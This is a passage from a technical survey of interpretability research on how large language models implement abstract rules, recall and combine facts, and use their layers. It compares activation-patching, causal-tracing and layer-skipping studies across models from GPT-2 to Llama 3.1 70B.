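The symbol abstraction heads clearly retain some information about the token, but a linear classifier trained on the outputs of either of the first two types distinguished A from B in prompts made of new tokens with about 98% accuracy. The role pattern was also weaker on prompts that the model got wrong, especially in symbolic induction heads (0.49, against 0.63 on correct prompts). These comparisons are not interventions, but they make it likely that the heads carry something more general than particular tokens.

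It is harder to establish whether that something is a symbol. In ABA and ABB, any item that plays the role of A is also the same as the first item, just as the second option in an ordinary multiple-choice question is also the one labelled B. The team partly separated role from position with the four-item rules AABA, ABCB and ABCC. The queries and keys of the symbolic induction heads correlated much more strongly with an item's place within its example (0.63 and 0.73) than with the role of the item before it (0.33 and 0.29). An ordinary induction head finds its target by the preceding token, so these heads are not simply induction heads that use symbols instead of tokens. They seem to find the right item by its place, which is closer to how the ordering IDs work in the belief study.

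The two kinds of induction head also seem largely separate. Across all heads in the model, the symbolic induction score and the ordinary induction score correlated at only 0.11. Yang and colleagues had found 0.13 in a first version of the paper, which used a tenth as many prompts for the patching scores.

### The stages recur in other tasks, with different heads

The team repeated the patching on two harder tasks. In letter-string analogies, the prompt shows [i j k] changing to [i j l], and the model must change another string in the same way. In verbal analogies, it must give a synonym or an antonym, depending on the examples. Llama 3.1 70B scored between 77% and 99% on the four versions, and patching again found the three types of head in early, intermediate and later layers.

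The heads often differed between tasks. Symbolic induction head scores on the identity rules and the letter strings correlated at 0.42. Between synonyms and antonyms, the correlation was −0.63, so heads that pushed towards the expected answer for one relation tended to push away from the expected answer for the other. It is therefore safer to say that the tasks share a sequence of stages than that they share a circuit.

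The letter-string task also requires a step that the identity rules don't, because the answer may be a letter that isn't in the unfinished example. The MLPs had their main effects in this task after the retrieval heads appeared. The model probably retrieves the old letter first, then uses MLPs to compute the next or previous one.

### What changes between 8 and 70 billion parameters

Yang and colleagues ran the identity-rule tests, with ten examples per prompt, on 13 models: four GPT-2 models, Gemma 2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 and 70 billion. Every model outside the GPT-2 family solved the task almost perfectly and had significant heads of all three types in the expected order. The sequence of stages therefore appears in models as small as 2 billion parameters, and in two families at 70 billion or more.

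However, any single head usually has a much smaller effect in the largest models. The table gives the approximate score of the strongest head of each type, taken from the paper's heat map scales.

| Model | Symbol abstraction | Symbolic induction | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.2 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
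| Gemma 2 2B | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.8 | 10 | 4 |

Except for Gemma's symbolic induction heads, patching a single head has a smaller effect in larger models. There are at least three possible reasons: a larger model may spread the computation across more heads, its later components may compensate more for a patch, or its logits may be on a different scale. Patching all the heads of each type together would help to separate these explanations, but the team patched only single heads and whole layers. In each case, a search that tests one head at a time has a smaller effect to detect at 70 billion parameters than at 8 billion.

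GPT-2 is the clear failure, as its models did poorly on the task and symbol abstraction heads "rarely emerged", according to Yang and colleagues' conference slides. For the ABB rule, none of the four GPT-2 models had a significant symbol abstraction head, although all four had significant heads of the other two types. The paper suggests that the full mechanism may appear only above a certain model size or amount of training data. Model size is the less convincing explanation, because GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, is almost as large as Gemma 2 2B, which has all three types.

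### Small networks can learn the first stage

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB task. Webb also co-wrote the Llama study. The transformers had the same layout as GPT-2 small and roughly 90 million parameters, and they developed three symbol abstraction heads in an early layer, so GPT-2's small size doesn't explain why it lacks them. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) similarly reports that a model with only two layers can learn abstract templates.

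The variety of the training data made the difference. To measure this, Li and Webb averaged the activations at the third item separately over many ABA prompts and many ABB prompts. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activation in a new prompt, at every layer, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer.

| Training data | Prompts that switched |
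|---|---|
| 200 different prompts | about 0% |
| 100,000 different prompts | 100% |
| 100 different tokens, 2 rules | 5% |
| 100 different tokens, 10 rules | 95% |
| Any token can play either role | 98% |
| Every token always plays the same role | about 0% |

The model trained on 100 tokens and two rules still solved new prompts, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model has this mechanism. When the researchers kept training well past that point, the switching rate eventually rose sharply.

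The small models lacked the rest of the Llama circuit, the symbolic induction heads and retrieval heads. The activation at the final position seemed to rotate gradually from layer to layer, until the right token was in the part of the vector that determines the output. The evidence for this comes from plots and linear probes. Li and Webb suspect that these two types of head require more varied rules and more uncertainty about which rule applies, but they did not test this.

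In the switching test, a plain feed-forward network with about 17 million parameters and no attention also switched on 100% of prompts. Li and Webb conclude that the mechanism doesn't depend on the transformer's design. The test detects a direction that represents the rule independently of the tokens. A network without heads can have such a direction, so the test can't establish that heads are involved.

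### Function vectors

The symbolic induction heads in Llama 3.1 70B are nearly the same as a set of heads that Todd, Li and colleagues (2024) had already described in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They studied prompts with a few examples of a task, such as giving a word's antonym, and averaged each head's output at the last position over many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and patched in one head's average at a time to see whether the right answer became more probable. They summed the average outputs of the most effective heads into a single vector, the function vector. When they added it to the residual stream of a prompt with no examples, the model often did the task.

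A function vector raised Llama 2 70B's average accuracy on six simple tasks, with no examples in the prompt, from below 10% to above 80%. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, accuracy rose from below 10% but stayed under 60%. The Llama result shows that a small share of a 70B model's heads can still carry a task in a form that works in another prompt. The comparison doesn't prove that function vectors improve with size, because the two models come from different families and the larger one is better at such tasks in general.

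In Llama 3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between a head's symbolic induction score and its contribution to function vectors. When they measured that contribution at the third item of each example instead, its correlation was 0.47 with the symbol abstraction score and 0.06 with the symbolic induction score. They infer that the model starts to build a function vector within each example and then combines the results at the end of the prompt.

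### More examples strengthen the same heads

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used interventions to test whether a function vector can replace the symbolic induction heads, which a correlation can't show. It tested only Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. In Gemma, adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy on the ABA rule from 1% to 86%. Accuracy here means following the rule the vector came from, since the prompts contain no rule. With the same vector, accuracy was only 13% when the retrieval heads were ablated, but 65% when the symbolic induction heads were ablated. For the ABB rule, ablating the symbolic induction heads made no difference. The vector can thus largely replace these heads, but it needs the retrieval heads to turn the rule into a token.

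These results required scaling the vector to 25 times its natural length. At its natural length, the vector raised accuracy on ABA only to 2%. The results therefore show what the retrieval heads can respond to, but are weaker evidence about what happens when the model reads ordinary examples.

Wessel also tested the effect of adding examples. With one example, Gemma follows the ABA rule only 17% of the time, but the leading heads of each type are already mostly the same as with ten. As examples are added, these heads' scores increase up to eightfold. Patching the three groups' outputs from a prompt with ten examples into a prompt with one raised accuracy from 17% to 88%. Patching 16 of the model's 208 heads into a prompt with no examples raised it from 1% to 56%, compared with less than 1% for random heads.

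Some of that gain could come from copying the answer, because the two prompts ended in the same tokens. Wessel therefore patched only the symbolic induction heads, using prompts that had the same rule but different tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this patch worked as well as one from matching prompts. In Gemma and Qwen, it kept half to three-quarters of the effect, so the heads in those models also seem to carry some information about particular tokens.

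Wessel concludes that examples amplify a circuit that is already in the weights. The informative result is that the model uses the same heads from the first example onwards and doesn't start using others. The components had to exist beforehand, because a prompt can't change a model's weights. At 70 billion parameters, the only evidence is that the strongest scores in the Llama 3.1 70B heat maps are roughly 1.2 to 1.5 times as high with ten examples as with two. In Llama 3.1 8B, Wessel's figures rise by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 over the same range. The smaller growth may be because the 70B model already does well with two examples.

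### Filter heads

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied how language models, mainly a 70B Llama model and Gemma 2 27B, pick items from a list, such as the fruit in "hammer, peach, bus". A small number of heads encode the condition ("is a fruit") in their queries at the end of the prompt. When the researchers copied these queries into a prompt with a different list and question, the model tended to pick the item that met the copied condition. This also worked across list formats and languages.

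Lieberum and colleagues had guessed, without causal evidence, that Chinchilla's content gatherers work in a similar way. The filter-head experiments provide that evidence, though for a different model and task. They don't show whether the heads arise because of model size, since the study didn't test for them in models of a few billion parameters.

Filter heads matter less when the question comes before the list, because the model can then mark each item while processing it, as small models seem to do with multiple-choice options. A patching study that tests only one order may miss one of the two mechanisms.

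## Do large models recall and combine facts in the same places as small ones?

Most of the tasks so far put the answer, or the information needed to work it out, in the prompt. But to complete "The Space Needle is in downtown", a model has to recall "Seattle" from its weights. The best-known account of where this happens is based on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers.

### Causal tracing in GPT-2 XL

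Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the vectors for the subject of a sentence, such as "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from answering "Seattle". They then restored one activation at a time to its value from a run without noise, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back.

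Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer 15 residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

Meng and colleagues then repeated the restoration with the MLPs at the subject's last token frozen in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. So the effect of restoring the lowest layers seems to depend on the MLPs in between. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs look up properties of the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

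GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion) gave similar traces, although attention in the first layers mattered more than in GPT-2. Some facts didn't fit the pattern. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" was the decisive token and "Electric" hardly mattered. The size of the MLP effect is also doubtful, because Zhang and Nanda later found that noise exaggerates the middle-layer peak in GPT-2 XL.

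### Has anyone repeated the trace at 70 billion parameters?

No known study fully repeats the small-model experiments on a model of 70 billion parameters or more. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) comes closest. It traced facts about capital cities in four models, including Llama 3.1 70B and the larger Mixtral 8x22B, to compare prompts in different languages. The facts generally appeared in similar layers regardless of the language.

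The main claim about GPT-2 XL is that its middle-layer MLPs recall facts. Schut and colleagues restored whole hidden states, which combine the outputs of the MLPs and attention heads, so their traces can't show that the same is true of a 70B model. They also tested only one kind of fact, capital cities.

In a more informative intervention, they mixed the hidden state for "capital of Canada" with the one for the Dutch "hoofdstad van Canada" in varying proportions, and let the model continue from the mixture. The model's accuracy generally stayed between its accuracies in the two languages. The representation of a fact therefore seems to have a part that the languages share and a part that determines the language of the answer. With mixtures of German and English, Llama 3.1 70B was more likely to answer in English.

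### Is there a single place to look for?

Newer work on smaller models makes it less clear what a successful replication should find. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a name must pass through before the model can recall a fact about it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is".

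They first found the earliest layer after which the name needs no more processing, by copying the name's activation from one layer into all later layers and checking that the model still answered "German". In their illustration, this is layer 9. They then tried to skip earlier layers. They fed Merkel's initial vector straight into layer 4 and the output of layer 4 into layer 8, while the skipped layers held activations for Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it doesn't need Merkel's activations in the skipped layers.

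Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. These sets usually ended in the early to middle part of the model, which agrees with Meng and colleagues. But most facts also had at least one deeper, longer alternative set that was sufficient when the researchers forced the model to use it. A trace that restores one activation at a time could easily miss such an alternative.

The wording of the prompt can also move the peak. In one example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for locating and editing facts, causal tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on the sentence. The model family may matter too. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early attention layers also contribute to recall in Qwen-family models of about 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

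In each layer, mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral send a token to a few of several alternative MLPs, called experts. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored the combined output of the experts at the last token of the prompt, and then the contribution of single experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert in layer 44 accounted for about half of the layer's average effect. In Mixtral 8x7B, restoring the expert they had singled out had less effect than restoring the other active expert in its layer, and the effect depended on the pair. Finding a layer that matters in the larger Mixtral 8x22B would therefore not show which of its experts matter.

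### Two facts in one question

A model can complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" by identifying the singer, Stevie Wonder, and then recalling his mother's name, Lula. Researchers call Stevie Wonder the bridge entity. The model could also answer correctly without taking both steps if the song and the answer often occur together in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) argues that tests should exclude such cases.

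*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested the two steps separately in Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The team, which is different from the one that ran the ABA and ABB experiments, wrote 45,595 two-step questions of 52 types.

For the first step, they applied the unembedding to the residual stream at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and read off the log-probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", which they call the entity recall score. They then changed the text, without intervening on the activations, so that the description no longer fitted him, for example to "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". A question counts as evidence for the first step if the score is higher with the right description.

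For the second step, the team did intervene on the model. At the same position, it moved the residual stream vector x of one layer in the direction that raises the recall score fastest:

x_new = x + α × (gradient of the recall score).

The team then calculated whether increasing α slightly from zero would make the model's predictions more like its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If so, a stronger signal for Stevie Wonder helps the model use its stored information about his mother. The test compares against the model's own one-step predictions, so it works even when the model predicts the wrong name for the mother.

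The table gives the share of questions that showed the expected change, at the layer where this share was highest. Chance is 0.5 throughout.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step, other song or entity | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| First step, other relation | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second step | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The evidence for the first step grows with model size, mostly between 13 and 70 billion parameters, but the evidence for the second step doesn't. From the 7B model to the 70B model, the number of question types with a share above 0.8 rose from 18 to 34 for the first step (with another entity) and fell from 10 to 5 for the second. Some types, such as questions about the president of the country with a given national anthem, did well on both steps at every size.

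Yang and colleagues suggest that the flat result for the second step might reflect a fundamental limitation of current architectures or training, but the result is fairly weak evidence for that. The test records only whether a tiny nudge helps or harms, not by how much, and replacing the whole vector could have a different effect. The nudge also follows the direction that makes the model more likely to output "Stevie", and a 70B model may pass the singer's identity to the second step in other directions. The team regards its results as a possible lower bound because it tested one position and one layer at a time.

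### When does Llama 3 70B resolve each step?

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied six models, the largest of which was Llama 3 70B. They first tried to remove questions that a model could answer without combining the two facts. For example, they dropped "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" for any model that answered "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then tested the 70B model on 656 questions that it answered correctly and 595 that it got wrong despite knowing both facts separately.

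The team used a method called Patchscopes to find where the bridge entity, John Lennon, appears. It copied the residual stream at "Imagine" into a placeholder in another prompt, which contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and let the model describe the placeholder. If the model described John Lennon, the copied vector must have encoded him. The team repeated this for every layer and noted the first one that produced a description of Lennon. It looked for "Yoko Ono" in the same way at the last token of the question.

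For correctly answered questions, the average layers were as follows.

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity first readable | Answer first readable | Gap in layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 16.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 3.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 8.7 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 | 8.5 |

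Biran and colleagues conclude that models resolve the bridge entity in early layers and the answer in later ones. The first step happens at "Imagine", the last token of the entity the first fact is about, which agrees with causal tracing. The second fact instead emerges at the end of the prompt.

The order is much less clear in the 70B model than in the others. It has the most layers but the smallest gap between the two averages, under 5% of its depth, compared with 23% in Llama 2 13B. The averages also come from different sets of questions, because the method found the bridge entity in 63% of cases and the answer in 86%. They don't show which came first in any particular question.

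The first readable layer is also a lenient measure. For each source layer of the 70B model, the team patched 80 target layers and sampled three continuations from each. They counted the source layer as readable if at least one of these 240 continuations succeeded. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), which questions whether the steps follow the order of the layers, uses the same method but filters the output, warning that output from shallow layers is noisy and may name the right entity by accident.

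The questions that the 70B model got wrong provide better evidence of a timing problem. Biran and colleagues looked for information passing from "Imagine" to the end of the prompt, partly by blocking attention between the two positions in seven layers at a time. In correct cases, they first detected it at layer 29.1 on average, about two layers after the bridge entity became readable. In wrong cases, they detected it at layer 20.1, although the bridge entity became readable only at layer 29.2. The model may therefore have passed information on before it had identified John Lennon. The scoring could explain part of the difference, though, because any change in the output counted as a detection in wrong cases, while only the loss of the right answer counted in correct cases.

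### Giving the model a second pass through its early layers

If the model identifies John Lennon too late, the remaining layers may lack what it needs to recall his spouse. Biran and colleagues tested this idea with back-patching. They ran a question the model had got wrong, saved the residual stream at one position in a later layer, and ran the question again with the saved vector inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. The earlier layers then process a vector that already contains the results of later ones. The method uses no information from another text and doesn't require researchers to supply the bridge entity.

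The table shows the number of wrong answers that at least one choice of layers repaired. The last column is the number of possible pairs of a later and an earlier layer.

| Model | Patch at end of first entity | Patch at end of prompt | Possible layer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% | 496 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% | 780 |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% | 496 |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% | 3,160 |
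| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% | 496 |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% | 630 |

For Llama 3 70B, 58% is about 344 of the 595 questions. The paper's headline figure of 66% comes from Pythia 6.9B.

These figures are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve, because the team picked the best pair for each question after seeing the answers. The 70B model also had over six times as many possible pairs as the 8B model, and so more chances of a lucky repair. That can't be the whole explanation, because the Pythia models had similar or higher repair rates with far fewer pairs. A useful control, which Biran and colleagues don't report, would insert equally large but irrelevant changes and count how often they also produced the right answer. They report that back-patching preserved 100% of correct answers, but this too required only one successful pair per question.

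The repairs show that the 70B model often has the knowledge it needs and fails to use it in a normal run. They are weaker evidence that its later layers lack the second fact. Hochman and colleagues found that deeper layers could also recall most facts in 8B models, though by longer routes. A late start might then leave too few layers to finish the recall, even if the fact is available there. Back-patching would help in either case. (Whether harder questions use more layers in general is a separate matter.)

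Replacing the bridge entity would test the two-step account more directly. If the account is right, swapping John Lennon for another performer inside the model should change the answer to that performer's spouse. *CaKE* (2025) replaced either the bridge entity or the second relation in Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and interprets the results as evidence for a two-step circuit. No known study has made such a swap, or repeated back-patching, in a model of 70 billion parameters or more.

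## What is lost when a layer of a large model is skipped?

Back-patching repaired many two-step answers by sending a result from a late layer back through the early layers, which suggests that late layers build on intermediate results less well than early ones do. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured how much the layers of Llama 3.1 70B build on one another. Deeper models generally score higher on benchmarks, but the extra layers may either allow longer chains of computation or divide the same computation into smaller steps.

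### Skipping one layer

The team first runs the model normally on a text and stores the residual stream before every layer. It then runs the same text again but skips one layer, s, by passing that layer's input straight on to the next. All later layers recompute their outputs from the altered stream. If h_l is the residual stream entering layer l, the layer's contribution is

c_l = h_(l+1) − h_l.

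With c′_l as the same layer's contribution in the run without layer s, the effect of s on a later layer l is

relative change = ‖c_l − c′_l‖ / ‖c_l‖,

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. Suppose a layer normally adds (3, 4), which has length 5, and adds (3, 1) after the skip. The difference has length 3, so the relative change is 0.6. A value of 0 means that the later layer did not respond to the skip, and a value of 1 means that its contribution changed by as much as its whole original length. The team also measured the distance between the output probabilities of the two runs.

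The texts were ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. For each pair of layers, the team took the largest relative change over all token positions and all ten problems, because a layer might be needed only rarely.

In a second version of the experiment, the team picked a position in the text, skipped the layer there and at all earlier positions, and measured the effects only at later positions. This version detects only what attention carries forward from the altered tokens.

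### Late layers mostly serve the current token

Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers contributed. Skipping one in the second half changed those contributions much less, but affected the output probabilities about as much as skipping one in the first half. When only effects on later tokens were measured, skipping a layer in the second half had hardly any effect on later layers or the output, unless it was one of a few layers at the very top.

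Csordás and colleagues conclude that layers in the first half of the model gather information and may build on one another's results, while layers in the second half make largely independent adjustments to the next-token prediction. In a worked solution containing "4 + 3 = 7" and later "7 × 2 = 14", a late layer can make "7" more likely at the first equals sign, but little of its output there would reach the position where the model predicts "14".

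Some of this difference is unavoidable. A layer can influence later tokens only through attention in the layers above it, and the last layer has none above it. But a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer model still has dozens of layers above it, so this limit can't explain why the effect is already so small there.

The result also applies only to a fixed text. When the model generates its own solution, late layers help choose each token, which then becomes part of the input. Late layers can therefore affect everything that follows through the text rather than through the residual stream.

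Measurements made without any intervention changed at about the same depth. Near the middle of the model, each layer's contribution became much shorter relative to the residual stream and went from mostly opposing the stream to mostly reinforcing it. When the team applied the unembedding after each layer, the result began to approach the model's final prediction from around that point.

### How strong is the evidence from ten problems?

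Taking a maximum strengthens the finding about later tokens, since even the largest effect was small and the typical effect was smaller. The large effect on the current prediction is weaker evidence, because it could come from a single token where two candidates were almost tied. Ten problems are also too few to rule out rare problems in which late layers do pass results forward.

Skipping a layer is a zero ablation of the whole layer, so later layers may be responding to an unfamiliar input rather than to a missing result. The measurements could therefore overstate how much the first half of the model depends on specific earlier results.

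The skip experiments gave the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and 405B. In the instruction-tuned 70B model, all layers mattered somewhat more for later tokens, but its two halves still differed sharply. The team did not report residual erasure or depth scores (the two tests described below) for the 405B model.

The pattern was weaker in the Qwen 3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters and different in Qwen 3 32B. In the 32B model, early layers seemed to work independently of one another across tokens until about layer 40, where a single layer moved much of the accumulated information forward. A boundary near the middle is therefore common in these models but not universal.

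Csordás and colleagues tested whether deeper models do anything new by training linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen2.5 14B from those of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, such as layer 14 of 28 with layer 24 of 48. This fits the idea that the larger model spreads similar work over more layers. However, the result comes from only one pair of models, and a map that predicts most of an activation can still miss a small part that is new.

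### Do harder problems use later layers?

A model that solves a problem in steps within one forward pass has to finish the first step before it can use the result. If the prompt were "(4 + 3) × 2 =", for example, the model might need the "2" only after computing 7. Information from the "2" should then still matter in layers where information from the "4" no longer does.

Residual erasure tests how late in the network a model still uses the information at a token's position. It replaces the residual stream at one token and one layer with an average over many GSM8K tokens, which contains nothing specific to the problem. The effect is measured as the largest change in the output probabilities over the answer tokens. If erasing "2" changes these probabilities at layer 30 but not at layer 45, the model has finished using that position by layer 45.

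The main example used Llama 3.1 8B, and the 70B model gave the same result. In arithmetic, all tokens mattered about equally until the middle of the model, and the numbers needed for later steps did not stay important longer than the other tokens. The result for a two-step factual question was less clear, but again the second half of the model showed little sign of using information from earlier tokens.

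The belief experiments limit how far this generalises. Llama 3 70B copied "coffee" from the story to the final token between layers 52 and 56 of 80. Erasing the hidden state at the drink's token at layer 45 would probably have changed the answer, so some tasks do depend on reading earlier tokens well into the second half of the model. The skip results can still hold for such a task, because the late layers at "coffee" only have to leave the stored information intact.

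To compare many problems at once, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

d = Σ(l × e_l) / Σe_l,

where e_l is the importance of layer l, measured by how much skipping it affects later tokens. If three layers have importances 3, 2 and 1, the score is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the importance of the third layer rises to 3, the score rises to 2.

The team used 20 examples for each difficulty level in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, whose questions chain several facts together. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. This is evidence against the idea that harder problems make late layers pass more results to later tokens. But the score leaves out effects on the current token, where late layers could also do more work. A model could also combine facts within the first half of its layers. In the two-step questions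 about performers' spouses, both names were on average readable by layer 31 of Llama 3 70B.

### Replies from studies of smaller models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, applied similar methods to Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined a model's effective depth as the point where it moves from computing new features to refining its prediction, and located this point in three ways. First, they found the layer where contributions start to reinforce the residual stream. For the other two, they applied the unembedding after each layer and measured the distance between the resulting distribution and the final one, and the overlap between their top five tokens.

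The table shows the effective depth of Qwen2.5 32B Instruct as a share of its 64 layers. AIME is a difficult high-school competition.

| Task | Reinforcement | Distance from final prediction | Overlap of top five tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| GSM8K | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The models did not use more of their layers on harder tasks. Models trained to write long chains of reasoning did not use more either, which suggests that they improve by using more tokens rather than more layers per token. The results depend far more on the measure than on the task. By the first measure, nearly a third of the layers only refine the prediction, while by the others less than a tenth do. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable.

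*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the earlier studies for defining difficulty loosely and for combining results over many answer tokens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) gives some support to the second criticism. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, the first token of a recalled name needed more layers than the tokens after it. Averaging over "New York City" would therefore partly hide the extra layers needed for "New".

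Curth and colleagues used family stories with one-token answers. A story might state that Michael has a son, John, who has a sister, Elizabeth, and the model has to complete "Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The stories needed 2 to 10 such links. In Llama 3.1 8B and a few other models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the right answer became readable several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference.

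The team also changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and restored the original activation at one position and layer. In longer stories, information about the relation generally moved to other tokens at earlier layers. It also reached the final token earlier when the stories contained only sibling relations, but not when the relations were more varied. The models seem to adjust their use of depth a little. No comparable single-token test exists for a 70B model, so it could do the same despite its flat depth score.

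Training may also matter. When Curth and colleagues retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the models used more layers for longer stories but lost their general language ability. Csordás and colleagues retrained Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic and found only a marginal change, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer.

### Removing up to half of the layers

Earlier studies removed layers to see how well the model performed without them. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models generally kept 72–95% of their original predictions, and those with more layers were more robust, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Among the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than deleting one, so some of their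 operations can apparently run in either order.

In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) removed blocks of layers from models including Llama 2 70B. For each block size, they chose the block whose input and output pointed in the most similar directions. They reasoned that if these layers barely change the residual stream, removing them will leave the next layer's input nearly the same. In some tests, they then repaired the model with a small amount of further training, which they call healing.

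Llama 2 70B scored about 69% on MMLU and kept most of that accuracy until 40–50% of its 80 layers (32 to 40) were removed. Its accuracy then dropped abruptly to the level of random guessing. The drop came at 45–55% across the Llama 2 models, about 35% for Mistral 7B and about 20% for the Qwen models, so the share of layers that can be removed depends heavily on the model family.

When Gromov and colleagues removed the deepest layers except the last, accuracy without healing soon fell towards chance. With healing, it was about as good as with the carefully chosen block. The deep layers are therefore of some use in the original model, even if further training can make up for their removal on this benchmark. Shemiranifar (2025), in *Void in Language Models*, instead skipped the layers that changed the length of the residual vector least. In Qwen2.5 7B, many of these lay between layers 4 and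 17 of 28, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 69.2% to 71.3% with about 30% of the layers in use.

Llama 2 70B got worse on GSM8K and HellaSwag as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suggest that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by pruning other models, but also finds that the results depend strongly on the task and the measure.

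The skip results suggest another explanation for the GSM8K results. If late layers refine each prediction, removing them might make every token slightly less reliable, and a single wrong number can ruin a solution. With 100 critical tokens and an extra 1% chance of error at each, only about 37% of otherwise correct solutions would survive. Gromov and colleagues tested whether errors build up this way and found that accuracy on MMLU stayed fairly flat under pruning, even when the model wrote out its reasoning first. However, MMLU is less sensitive to such errors than GSM8K, because the model can choose the right letter after a flawed explanation.

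### Does removing one component understate its role?

If many layers make small adjustments, removing one will have a small effect. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, estimate how small. They fitted the losses of about 200 Chinchilla training runs with separate terms for width, depth and training data. The depth term was approximately

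c / ℓ^1.2,

where ℓ is the number of layers, c is a constant and the exponent has an uncertainty of 0.3. They simplify this to c/ℓ and suggest that most layers act like repeated noisy estimates, whose errors partly cancel when added.

Under c/ℓ, a model with 11 layers instead of 12 has a loss higher by c/132. With 79 layers instead of 80, the increase is c/6,320, about 48 times smaller. The formula describes separately trained models, so removing a layer from a finished model should raise the loss more, since the other layers had no chance to adapt. The averaging explanation is less certain than the fit because it rests on toy networks and on the activations of fairly small models.

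A small effect from skipping a layer can accurately reflect how much that layer contributes. Suppose the right answer leads by 6 logits and 30 layers each contribute 0.2 of that lead. If the contributions simply add up, removing one layer lowers the lead by 0.2, exactly its share. The right answer would still lead after the loss of any 29 of these layers, so accuracy could stay flat through many removals without any redundancy. Removal understates a layer's role only when there is backup behaviour, meaning that other layers compensate for the missing one. The lead might then stay near 6 after any single removal, even though the 30 layers together supply all of it.

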